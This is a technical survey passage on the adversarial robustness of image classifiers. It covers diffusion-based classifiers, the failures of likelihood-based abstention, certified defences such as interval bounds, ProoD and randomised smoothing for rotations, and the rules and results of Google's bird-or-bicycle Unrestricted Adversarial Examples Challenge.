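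Diffusion models generate much better photographs than the generators in ABS. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turned one into a classifier. A class-conditional diffusion model receives a noisy image $x_t$ and a class label y, and predicts the noise ε in the image. The correct label should make this prediction more accurate. If the image shows a bicycle, for example, the network can separate spokes from noise more accurately with the label "bicycle" than with the label "bird".

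Computing p(x | y) exactly is impractical, but the average denoising error provides a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\log p(x \mid y) \geq -E_y(x) + C, \qquad E_y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|_2^2\right]$$

The weights $w_t$ set how much each noise level counts, and C is a small constant. If the bound is tight and all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule becomes

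$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-E_y(x))}{\sum_k \exp(-E_k(x))}$$

For example, suppose we add noise to a picture at three levels. With the label "bird", the weighted errors are 30, 41 and 34, which average 35. With "bicycle", they are 29, 37 and 30, which average 32. The difference of 3 gives bicycle a probability of about 95%. Averages of 335 and 332 would give the same 95%, even though both labels fit far worse. Chen and colleagues' classifier never abstains, so it has no threshold for rejecting such a picture.

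On its own, this classifier labelled 93.55% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 35.94% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255. Chen and colleagues found that its denoising errors on attacked images were much larger than an ideal model's would be. They therefore added likelihood maximisation, which adjusts the image before classification to reduce its denoising error without using a class label. It runs for five iterations and may change each pixel by up to 8. The combined system is called the Robust Diffusion Classifier, or RDC.

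They also worked out how an ideal diffusion model would classify images, and it achieved 100% accuracy under attack. But they defined "ideal" as having the lowest possible error on both the training and the test photographs, so the model effectively contained the test photographs and their labels. The result is therefore little evidence of how well such a model would classify new pictures.

### Attacks on the diffusion classifier

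Chen and colleagues tested RDC on 512 CIFAR-10 photographs. The ℓ∞ limit was 8 out of 255, and the ℓ2 limit was 0.5 with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Slight warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ changes | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 75.59% | 47.07% | 64.06% | 39.65% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
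| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

RDC beats the adversarially trained network even on the changes that network was trained to resist. However, every attack in the table makes a limited change to a known photograph, so the results do not show how RDC would handle recoloured or newly generated pictures.

The warping column is also hard to interpret. The diffusion classifier on its own has the same accuracy with and without the warping attack, although it loses almost 58 points under pixel changes. It may resist warping, or the attack may have been too weak. RDC's average lead over ℓ∞ adversarial training is 34.5 points across the three attacks, but only 8.5 points when warping is excluded.

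RDC is hard to attack because the gradient has to pass through likelihood maximisation. Chen and colleagues had enough memory to compute the exact gradient only for a version with one maximisation step instead of five. That version kept 69.53% accuracy under the exact attack and 69.92% under an attack that ignored likelihood maximisation. They conclude that the approximate attack is good enough, but its errors could matter more over five steps.

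Randomness is another concern, because each step of likelihood maximisation uses one random noise level. When Chen and colleagues put likelihood maximisation in front of an ordinary classifier, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was 71.68%. A more exact calculation, using all the noise levels at every step, reduced it to 2.34%, so much of that system's protection evidently came from randomness. RDC depends on randomness less, since the same change lowered the accuracy of one version from 80.07% to 73.24%.

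One experiment suggests that modelling images does contribute to robustness. Chen and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture using an ordinary classification loss. Its accuracy was 82.48% on unaltered test photographs but 0% under attack, so neither the architecture nor the random noise was enough to make it robust.

Attackers can counter a defence's randomness by averaging gradients over many random draws. DiffPure, an earlier defence, cleans images with a diffusion model. Chen and colleagues cut its accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53% by combining this averaging with exact gradients. They report that RDC's gradients vary much less between runs, so averaging should help less against RDC.

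A more recent case shows how easily such evaluations go wrong. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained ordinary classifiers on a diffusion model's internal features. One version had a reported accuracy of 46% under AutoAttack but only 33.4% under APGD, a type of attack included in AutoAttack, so the first figure looks too high. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that simple averaging could reduce it to 17.3%, and that diffusion features still need robust training to be competitive. These results do not refute RDC, which works differently. However, all the RDC figures above come from its designers, and an independent attack would be a stronger test.

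A follow-up, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), proves that related classifiers are robust, but again only to changes within a certain distance of an image.

RDC's slowness is a practical obstacle. It takes 1.43 seconds per picture on one graphics card, compared with about 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would take about 43 while RDC labelled one. Without a modification that predicts the noise for all ten classes at once, RDC takes 9.86 seconds per picture. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, reports that RDC needs several hundred times as much computation to run as that defence.

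### When unlikely pictures get high likelihoods

Abstaining by likelihood works only if the model gives low likelihoods to pictures that fit no class. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) tested this with flow models, which can compute p(x | y) exactly. The researchers set a threshold that accepted 78.6% of real CIFAR-10 test photographs, then gradually blended pairs of photographs from different classes. For all 1,179 pairs, every blend passed, and on average the models gave the blends slightly higher likelihoods than real photographs. On MNIST, by contrast, every blend passed for only 0.5% of pairs.

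If the classifier accepts a picture that is half cat and half lorry, its threshold fails to reject unclear pictures. This is not a confident mistake, because judges would discard the picture. An attack that moved between classes in this way, while staying within a norm ball, found an accepted mistake for every CIFAR-10 image tested and for none of the MNIST digits.

Fetaya and colleagues attribute the failure to how little an image's class affects its likelihood. Encoding a CIFAR-10 picture with their models takes roughly 10,000 bits, and knowing which of the ten classes it belongs to saves at most 3.3 of them. A log-likelihood gap of 11.5 between two classes is enough for 99.999% confidence in the likelier one, but log-likelihoods vary far more than that from one photograph to another. A picture of a bicycle can therefore be less likely under the bird model than under the bicycle model and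 still pass a likelihood threshold set for real birds.

An easier classification task does not solve this. When Fetaya and colleagues put handwritten digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds, their model labelled 98% of the images correctly but again gave high likelihoods to blends. Birds and bicycles are also easy to tell apart, and photographs of them have equally varied backgrounds.

Fetaya and colleagues prove with an artificial example that even an almost perfect model can make undetectable mistakes. Nearly all members of class A lie in a thin shell around a ball, and a tiny share lie inside the ball. An even smaller share of class B also lies inside, so points there should be labelled A. The model represents class B exactly but spreads class A evenly over the ball and shell. In many dimensions, almost all the volume is in the shell, so the model puts far too little of class A inside the ball.

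A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. In that many dimensions, with a shell 1% as thick as the ball's radius, the model puts only about 5 in 10¹⁴ of class A inside the ball. If the true shares inside the ball are 1 in 10,000 for A and 1 in 100 million for B, the model confidently labels points there as B. An attacker can move almost any member of A into the ball with a change of at most 1% of the radius. This raises its likelihood, so a likelihood threshold does not catch it. Photographs may not have this geometry, but the example rules out a general guarantee based only on how closely the model matches the data.

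Other work found the same weakness in abstention. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), which Fetaya and colleagues cite, Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models can give higher average likelihoods to a different dataset than to test images of the kind they trained on. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) says that existing models do not reliably give low likelihoods to out-of-distribution inputs, especially ones an attacker has altered. It instead uses adversarially trained models of each class, which are about as accurate as robust ordinary classifiers. Diffusion models might be better at recognising when to abstain, but Chen and colleagues' experiments cannot show this because RDC always gives a label.

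### Shape, texture and background

Some evidence from outside norm balls is more favourable. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) used text-to-image models to classify pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a bottle with the texture of a bear. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, Google's Imagen chose the shape 99% of the time, compared with an average of 96% for people and 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This preference for shape could help against attacks that change texture.

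However, a preference for shape does not guarantee robustness. Across 17 sets of difficult images, Imagen's accuracy was 71%, compared with 80% for a very large ordinary classifier, and all three generative models were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects. When Jaini and colleagues added noise during training and testing, ResNet-50's preference for shape rose to 78%, but its accuracy on the 17 sets fell from 56% to 43%.

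Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether generative classifiers rely less on misleading clues. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, a diffusion classifier was 79.4% accurate, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training. Li and colleagues' explanation is that an ordinary network learns little more once the background gives the right answer, while a generative model still has to account for the bird. In a simple artificial task, however, the generative method did worse when the genuine clue was noisy.

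Neither study included an attacker. Their pictures are far from the training photographs in ways that a norm ball does not cover, which makes them relevant to unrestricted inputs. But the results measure accuracy on fixed collections, not worst-case accuracy. A white-box attacker could search for backgrounds that favour the wrong class. Denoising error adds up over the whole picture, so leaves and sky typical of bird photographs might outweigh the thin frame of a bicycle. Even without such a search, the diffusion classifier mislabelled about one in five pictures in the hardest Waterbirds group.

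## Certificates for trained networks, including for chosen classes

The diffusion classifier's evaluation could use only approximate attacks, so a better attack may still lower its score, as happened with CCAT. A certificate removes this doubt for the inputs it covers by proving that no attack within a stated set can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. This requires an exact definition of the set and a proof that is practical to compute for a network with millions of weights.

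### Interval bounds

One simple way to get such a proof is to follow ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If every pixel may change by up to 8, a program stores the lowest and highest value of each pixel. It then works out the lowest and highest value of every number in the first layer, and continues layer by layer up to the class scores. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use this method, which is called interval bound propagation. For a layer with weights W and constants b, inputs between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ give outputs between

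$$\underline{z} = W_+\,\underline{x} + W_-\,\overline{x} + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \overline{z} = W_+\,\overline{x} + W_-\,\underline{x} + b$$

Here $W_+$ contains only the positive weights and $W_-$ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. An output is largest when the inputs with positive weights are as high as possible and those with negative weights are as low as possible. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the program can apply it to both ends of the range.

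Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and its bird score exceeds its bicycle score by 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.1. This gap is smallest when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.6, which gives 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.1. It is largest when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, which gives 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7. The gap is always positive, so the label is "bird" for every permitted input. Softmax turns the largest gap into a confidence of 67%, so no permitted input can receive a higher confidence. If the classifier abstains below 90%, it will abstain on all of these inputs.

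The bounds are exact in this example, but they become looser in deeper networks because the method does not track how intermediate numbers depend on each other. If one layer makes two copies of x₁ and the next subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but interval bounds give a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because they are computed as if the copies could vary separately. Over many layers, such errors can make the final range too wide to prove anything. Developers therefore include the bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow.

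### Low confidence far from the data

ACET and RATIO lower a network's confidence on unfamiliar images, but they offer no proof that it stays low. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a proof by changing the classifier's design. Their method, CCU, adds two density models to the network, one for photographs of the known classes and one for a large collection of background images. With $s_k(x)$ for the network's own confidence in class k, the combined confidence is

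$$\hat{p}(k \mid x) = \frac{s_k(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{K}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Where the background model dominates, the classifier gives nearly the same confidence to each of the K classes. Training rewards correct labels on photographs, equal confidence on background images, and density models that fit their data.

Each density model is a sum of 100 bell curves. These sums model photographs much less accurately than a flow or diffusion model does, but their values are easy to bound everywhere. Training keeps every background curve wider than every curve for the known classes, so the background model always gives the higher density far from the data. The system's confidence there falls towards 1/K, even though the ReLU network inside it may have confidence close to 1.

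The same design gives a bound over a ball around any image. If r is an upper bound on $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ in the ball, then

$$\hat{p}(k \mid x) \leq \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1 + K r}{1 + r}$$

With ten classes, the confidence cannot exceed 10.9% if r is 0.01, but it could reach 55% if r is 1.

Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the minimum. They then searched these balls for images on which other classifiers were more confident than on a typical test photograph. The search succeeded every time against ordinary networks on all five datasets, and at most 3.5% of the time against ACET. The loss of accuracy was small on CIFAR-10, where the error rate rose from 5.6% to 5.8%, but larger on CIFAR-100, from 23.3% to 25.9%.

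However, noise is the easiest kind of image to reject. Bitterwolf and colleagues bounded CCU's confidence on images whose pixels could all change by a small amount, but the bounds were too weak to guarantee any detection.

### Low confidence around unfamiliar photographs

Bitterwolf and colleagues' own method, GOOD, applies interval bounds to photographs of unfamiliar things. For each pair of classes k and l, it computes an upper bound $u_{kl}$ on how far the score of k can exceed the score of l within a norm ball. The confidence anywhere in the ball is then at most

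$$\max_k \; \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

where $u_{kk}$ is 0. If there are ten classes and no score can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%.

Training adds a loss for each background image z to the usual loss on labelled photographs:

$$\log\left(\frac{\left(\max_{k,l} u_{kl}(z)\right)^2}{2} + 1\right)$$

The logarithm keeps the very large bounds early in training from outweighing everything else. Some background images for CIFAR-10 showed objects from the ten known classes, and forcing low confidence around those images would also lower confidence on ordinary photographs. The GOOD80 variant therefore uses worst-case bounds only for the 80% of background images with the lowest bounds. In one example, GOOD80 guarantees confidence below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of a photograph of a chimpanzee, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

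Bitterwolf and colleagues measure detection as in the RATIO experiments, by comparing the classifier's confidence on a random ordinary photograph with its confidence on a random foreign image. The guaranteed score is the chance that the confidence on the photograph exceeds the upper bound on confidence within the whole ball around the foreign image. Without a usable bound, the guaranteed score is zero.

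On SVHN, the photographed digits, GOOD's guaranteed score was at least 97.3% against each of three sets of ordinary photographs, with changes of up to 0.03 and worst-case bounds on all background images. Its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training. A score this high also guarantees that a threshold accepting 80% of ordinary digits will reject most foreign images. If a foreign image might pass that threshold, its upper bound is at least as high as the threshold, so at most 80% of the digits can rank above it in the comparison. For the overall score to reach 97.3%, the classifier must provably reject at least 86% of the foreign images under every permitted change.

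The results on CIFAR-10 were much weaker. GOOD80 had a guaranteed score of 42.3% against CIFAR-100 photographs changed by up to 0.01. Its accuracy of 90.1% equalled ordinary training on the same architecture, but deeper networks are more accurate, and interval bounds are too loose for them.

### Separating the proof from the classifier

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this restriction by training two networks. A deep network chooses the class, and a shallow one, the discriminator, estimates the probability d(x) that the image belongs to any known class. Their system, ProoD, combines them as

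$$\hat{p}(k \mid x) = s_k(x)\,d(x) + \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - d(x)\right)$$

Since $s_k(x)$ is at most 1, the combined confidence in a norm ball cannot exceed

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'} d(x')$$

The proof therefore only has to cover the discriminator. With two classes, if d stays below 0.2 throughout the ball, the confidence stays below 60%, even if an attacker fools the deep network completely.

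The discriminator computes a score g and converts it to a probability, $d = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. Its training loss treats known and unknown images differently:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\log d(x)\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim B}\left[\log\left(1 - \overline{d}(z)\right)\right]$$

The loss uses the probability d itself for photographs x of the known classes, drawn from D, and an upper bound $\overline{d}$ on d over the ball for images z from the background collection B. Interval bounds on g provide $\overline{d}$. An attacker can therefore make the system abstain on a familiar object, which the bird-or-bicycle rules allow, but the proof limits how confident the system can become near an unfamiliar one. The weights in the discriminator's last layer are all negative. As an input grows without limit, the numbers entering this layer normally grow too, so g falls and the confidence approaches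 1/K.

Before training the deep network, Meinke and colleagues add a constant to g so that the discriminator does not reject too many ordinary photographs. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which raises a probability of 50% to 95%. Adding the constant preserves performance on ordinary images but weakens the guarantee. The table compares networks trained under the same conditions on CIFAR-10, with permitted changes of 0.01. Outlier exposure trains a network to have low confidence on background images, without using attacks.

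| Training | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 images, score without attack | CIFAR-100 images, guaranteed score | SVHN images, score without attack | SVHN images, guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 90.0% | 0% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 91.1% | 0% | 97.3% | 0% |
| GOOD80 | 87.4% | 76.7% | 47.1% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 98.3% | 53.3% |

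ProoD gives guarantees similar to GOOD's with almost no loss of accuracy, and it also works on larger images. When the known classes were nine groups of animals from ImageNet, its guaranteed scores were 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft, and its accuracy was 97.25%.

These scores are a poor guide to how a classifier performs when it has to use one threshold. Meinke and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary photographs passed. In the worst case that the proof allows, between 99.9% and 100% of foreign images would also pass, on every dataset they tested. Actual attacks on the CIFAR-10 system got at least 98.7% of foreign images past the threshold, so loose bounds do not explain the result. A stricter threshold would reject more foreign images, but a guaranteed score near 50% does not imply a useful rejection rate, even when the classifier rejects a fifth of ordinary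 photographs.

The proofs still have an advantage over testing alone. ATOM, an uncertified method, was reported to have almost perfect scores against attacked images. But when Meinke and colleagues attacked its CIFAR-10 network more carefully, with smaller changes than it was trained to resist, it scored only 14.4% against CIFAR-100 images.

For the bird-or-bicycle task, the background images would have to be distorted birds and bicycles instead of chimpanzees. The guarantee would then bound confidence within a ball around each of these images, but it still would not cover images outside those balls.

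### Rotation, brightness and other transformations

Certificates can also close the gaps that a grid search over angles leaves. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, certify all the angles in a range at once, and do the same for changes in brightness, contrast, size, position and blur. If φ(x, α) is the photograph x after a transformation of strength α, the certificate guarantees that

$$F(\phi(x, \alpha)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in S$$

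The developer fixes the set S in advance, for example as all rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

The method uses randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's single answer with a vote. For brightness, the program makes many copies of the photograph, adds a random amount to all the pixels of each copy, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the random amounts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A$, and every other label has at most $p_B$. With Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the normal distribution function, the vote cannot change for any brightness shift smaller than

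$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

If σ is 0.4 and the network classifies at least 90% of the random copies as "bird", the certificate covers every shift of up to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof works because a shifted photograph produces many of the same random copies as the original, so a moderate shift cannot eliminate a large majority.

Rotation is harder because rotating a digital image by 15 degrees twice gives slightly different pixels from rotating it by 30 degrees once. Li and colleagues therefore sample many closely spaced angles, typically several hundred for a CIFAR-10 image. They use random pixel noise to certify a Euclidean ball around each rotated image, then compute how much the pixel values can change between neighbouring angles. If this change, measured as a Euclidean distance, is always smaller than the balls' radius, the balls cover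 every angle in between.

The table gives the share of 500 test photographs that TSS labels correctly and certifies for the whole range. For comparison, it also gives the accuracy of an ordinary network under attacks within the same range.

| Permitted change | CIFAR-10, TSS certified | CIFAR-10, ordinary network attacked | ImageNet, TSS certified | ImageNet, ordinary network attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
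| Brightness, up to 40% | 87.0% | 42.6% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 82.4% | 9.6% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation, up to 30° | 63.6% | 21.4% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Size, up to 30% | 58.8% | 51.2% | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation up to 30°, brightness up to 20%, and pixel changes up to a Euclidean distance of 0.05 | 55.2% | 0.4% | 26.6% | 14.0% |

Certificates for brightness and contrast are strong even on ImageNet. For rotation and resizing, the ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy under attack is higher than the accuracy TSS can certify for its own network. This comparison favors the ordinary network, since stronger attacks could lower its accuracy, but TSS's network also did worse under the same resizing attacks. The probabilities in the vote are estimated from random samples, so these certificates hold with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

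Separate certificates for rotation and brightness do not cover a picture with both changes, so the last row needs its own calculation. A certificate for rotations of up to 30 degrees also gives no guarantee at 31 degrees.

### Unequal protection between classes

All these figures are averages over classes, so they can hide a class with hardly any protection. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 8 out of 255. The network correctly labelled 93% of unaltered car photographs and 67% of attacked ones, but only 65% and 17% for cats. The training set had the same number of photographs of each class, and ordinary training did not produce such large differences between classes.

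An attacker who can choose the image would start with cats. A developer who needs protection for one class should therefore measure that class's protection separately, and can also weight the most important mistakes most heavily in training.

### A cost for each kind of mistake

Zhang and Evans (2019), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, let the developer set a cost $C_{yk}$ for each case in which an attacker turns a picture of class y into an apparent member of class k. Most certified training treats all these mistakes as equally serious. The bird-or-bicycle goal gives a very simple cost matrix:

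| The picture shows | Answer "bird" | Answer "bicycle" | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bird | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A bicycle | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Their training method adds the costs to an earlier certified method by Wong and Kolter. With $u_{ky}$ again for the upper bound on how far the score of class k can exceed that of the true class y in the ball, the loss for one photograph is essentially

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha \log\left(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} C_{yk}\, e^{u_{ky}(x)}\right)$$

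The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered photographs, and α sets the weight of the second. Suppose a picture shows a bird and labeling it "bicycle" has a cost of 1. If the bicycle score provably stays at least 2 below the bird score, the logarithm is 0.13. If the bound allows the bicycle score to be 2 above the bird score, the logarithm is 2.13. Mistakes with a cost of zero drop out of the sum, so the network does not have to give up accuracy to prevent them.

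Zhang and Evans tested small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with several cost matrices. Their method substantially reduced the share of images for which an attacker might cause a costly mistake, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. The networks had to resist only small pixel changes.

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to randomised smoothing, which makes it practical for larger networks. A cost-sensitive certificate has to rule out only the costly label changes, so it can cover a larger ball than an ordinary smoothing certificate, which has to rule out every change.

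For example, suppose the noisy copies of a bird picture receive 60% of votes for "bird", 35% for abstaining and 5% for "bicycle". With abstention as the runner-up, the formula gives a certified radius of 0.32σ. If we only need to rule out "bicycle", $p_B$ is 5% and the radius is 0.95σ, about three times as large. Within the larger ball, the system may start to abstain, but "bicycle" cannot win the vote. The bird-or-bicycle goal requires this guarantee, but the certificate provides it only for images inside the ball.

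### Certifying one class of two

Sometimes only one kind of error matters. A malware author wants a filter to classify a malicious program as harmless, but has no reason to make a harmless program look malicious. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, designed a network for such cases. Computing a certificate for the network's sensitive class takes one short calculation.

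The network first computes features φ(x), which can move by at most L for each unit of change in the input. A second part, g, turns the features into a score, and the answer is the sensitive class when the score is positive. The design forces g to be convex, or bowl-shaped. A convex function never dips below its tangent, so the slope at one point limits how far the score can fall anywhere else. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of

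$$\frac{g(\phi(x))}{L\,\|\nabla g(\phi(x))\|_*}$$

where the lower part measures how steeply the score can change. With a score of 3, a slope of 2 and L equal to 1, the certified radius is 1.5. The tangent gives no upper limit on the score, so the method cannot certify the other class in the same way.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the design on malware and on pairs of classes from standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10. They certified substantial radii in several norms, using far less computation than competing methods.

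A bird-or-bicycle classifier needs protection against errors in both directions. Two of these networks could provide it, one with birds as the sensitive class and the other with bicycles. The system would answer "bird" only if the bird network gave a positive score and the bicycle network did not, and the reverse for "bicycle". Otherwise it would abstain. If a picture of a bicycle had a positive bicycle score, the system would be certified never to answer "bird" within some ball around that picture. It is still unknown whether convex networks can recognise varied photographs well enough to answer on 80% of them.

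### Sets that nobody can write down

Every certificate here starts from a known image and covers a set that a developer can define with a formula, such as a norm ball or a range of angles. Wong and Kolter also certified larger sets by applying randomised smoothing to the inputs of their image generator, which had learned certain kinds of lighting and corruption. The guarantee covers pictures that this generator can make from a given photograph, but may not cover those that a different generator makes.

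Certifying each new picture as it arrives does not solve the problem either. If an attacker submits a picture of a strange bicycle that the network labels "bird", the network may keep that label throughout a large ball around the picture. The program would then issue a valid certificate for a wrong answer, because the certificate proves only that the label stays the same within the ball.

A program would need an exact description of every image that people would call a bird to certify the full goal, and that description would amount to a perfect classifier, which nobody has.

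## Contests and adaptive attacks

Organisers can offer money to anyone who finds a picture that a classifier gets wrong, which is useful because no program can certify the classifier on every picture that people would call a bird. In September 2018, Brown and Olsson at Google announced a contest of this kind, the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge. The value of surviving it depends on how many capable people attack and how much freedom the rules give them.

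### The rules of the bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues planned a contest with no end date. A defender's classifier may use any method to decide when to abstain. Attackers get its weights, its training code and the code that runs it. They may photograph a bird, render one in 3D, edit a composite or use an image generator. A single image defeats a defence if human labellers confirm that the classifier made a confident mistake on it.

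A new defence must resist every attack image submitted so far, which rules out copies of broken defences. Its code must be readable, which rules out programs that are secure only because nobody can understand them. It must also process at least one image a minute on a P100, a graphics card of the time.

Attackers earn money only by breaking a staked defence, which is one with a small prize attached. Every few weeks a review board stakes the entries it thinks have a chance. A team can also stake its own defence by putting up the prize money, which it gets back if nobody breaks the defence.

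Half of the prize pool goes to the first defence that stays unbroken for 90 days after staking. If several defences from the same batch survive, they share it. The other half pays attackers. The organisers collect pictures until midnight each Friday, then publish them all and send them to the taskers. Teams that break the same defence in the same week split the prize for breaking it. The proposal left the size of the pool open, but a small pool would attract little effort and make survival less impressive.

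Each team may submit ten pictures a day, because people have to check every one. This hardly limits the search, since attackers can run the classifier on their own computers and submit only pictures that already fool it. A slow classifier limits the search more. At the minimum permitted speed, an attacker with one P100 GPU could test about 130,000 pictures in 90 days, which is few for an attack that needs thousands of tries per picture.

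A defender who finds a picture ambiguous can appeal to the review board, which either asks more taskers or decides for itself. Attackers can appeal in exceptional cases, though uploading a similar picture will usually be easier. Before paying the main prize, the board re-examines every picture the taskers rejected, in case one was a valid break.

### What the 80% rule requires

Brown and colleagues give three versions of the rule that keeps a classifier from abstaining on every image. In the main text, the classifier must reach 80% accuracy on a private "eligibility" set of clean photographs. In one appendix, it may abstain on at most 20% of the set, and in another it must have "perfect accuracy on 80%" of it.

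Suppose the set has 1,000 photographs, and a classifier labels 820 correctly, mislabels 30 and abstains on 150. It passes under the first two wordings but fails under the third if that wording forbids wrong answers. The third fits the contest best. Taskers have already agreed on every photograph in the set, so each of the 30 wrong labels is a confident mistake, and an attacker who found a similar photograph could win with it.

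Because the eligibility photographs are private, a defender would find it difficult to build a classifier that answers only on them and abstains on everything else. The classifier has to answer on photographs its designers have never seen, so it will also answer on similar ones from an attacker. A team that entered many classifiers could slowly learn about the set by seeing which ones passed. Brown and colleagues therefore reserve the right to run further tests, and they cite a 2015 press report about an AI competition that barred a Baidu team.

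A defence may abstain whenever a picture shows signs of tampering, and winning this way would be a real success. The defence would still have to label unaltered photographs correctly, including the strangest ones attackers could find.

### The warm-up

The organisers wanted defences to beat three fixed attacks before they opened the contest. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's home page, lists 1,000 images from a spatial attack, 1,000 from SPSA and 100 from the boundary attack. The spatial attack is a grid search over rotations and shifts. The other two change pixels within a norm ball.

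SPSA estimates the gradient without using the weights. Like the query-based attack on diffusion latents, it averages the effects of many random changes, but it tries each change in both directions. The boundary attack needs only the label that the classifier outputs. It starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original photograph, keeping it just on the wrong side of the border between the classes.

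The table gives accuracy at 80% coverage.

| Entry | Clean | Common corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, trained on bird-or-bicycle photographs | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Undefended network, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

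ImageNet training helped a lot against rotation but not at all against small pixel changes. A parallel test on two classes of handwritten digits showed the opposite pattern. A baseline using Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training classified every clean digit correctly but none under the spatial attack.

### The local linearity regulariser

The last entry came from Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind. Uesato was first author of the 2018 paper from which the organisers took SPSA. According to the entry's documentation, *Unrestricted Adversarial Challenge*, the pair started from an ImageNet network trained with a local linearity regulariser, then adversarially trained it on the contest's photographs.

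Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) designed the regulariser in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* to address a problem with adversarial training. To save time, developers often limit the training attack to one or two gradient steps. Training can then make the loss jagged around each photograph, so that the gradient no longer leads this weak attack to the errors. A stronger attack still finds them.

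If the loss ℓ were a flat slope near a photograph x, the gradient would predict exactly how much any change δ raises it. The regulariser measures the worst failure of this prediction within the norm ball:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \left| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{T}\nabla \ell(x) \right|$$

Suppose the loss on a photograph of a bird is 0.1, which means 90% confidence in "bird". The gradient predicts that a certain change to the photograph would raise the loss to 0.3, or 74% confidence. The change actually raises the loss to 2.4, or 9% confidence. The prediction is off by 2.1, and an attacker who relied on the gradient would have overlooked this change.

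By the triangle inequality, no permitted change can alter the loss by more than the predicted amount plus the worst failure:

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \leq |\delta^{T}\nabla \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x)$$

Training therefore adds both terms on the right to the ordinary loss, each with its own weight, using the δ where the prediction error is largest. A search has to find that δ, so γ is an estimate and the bound isn't a certificate. The search needs fewer steps than adversarial training, which made training on ImageNet about five times faster.

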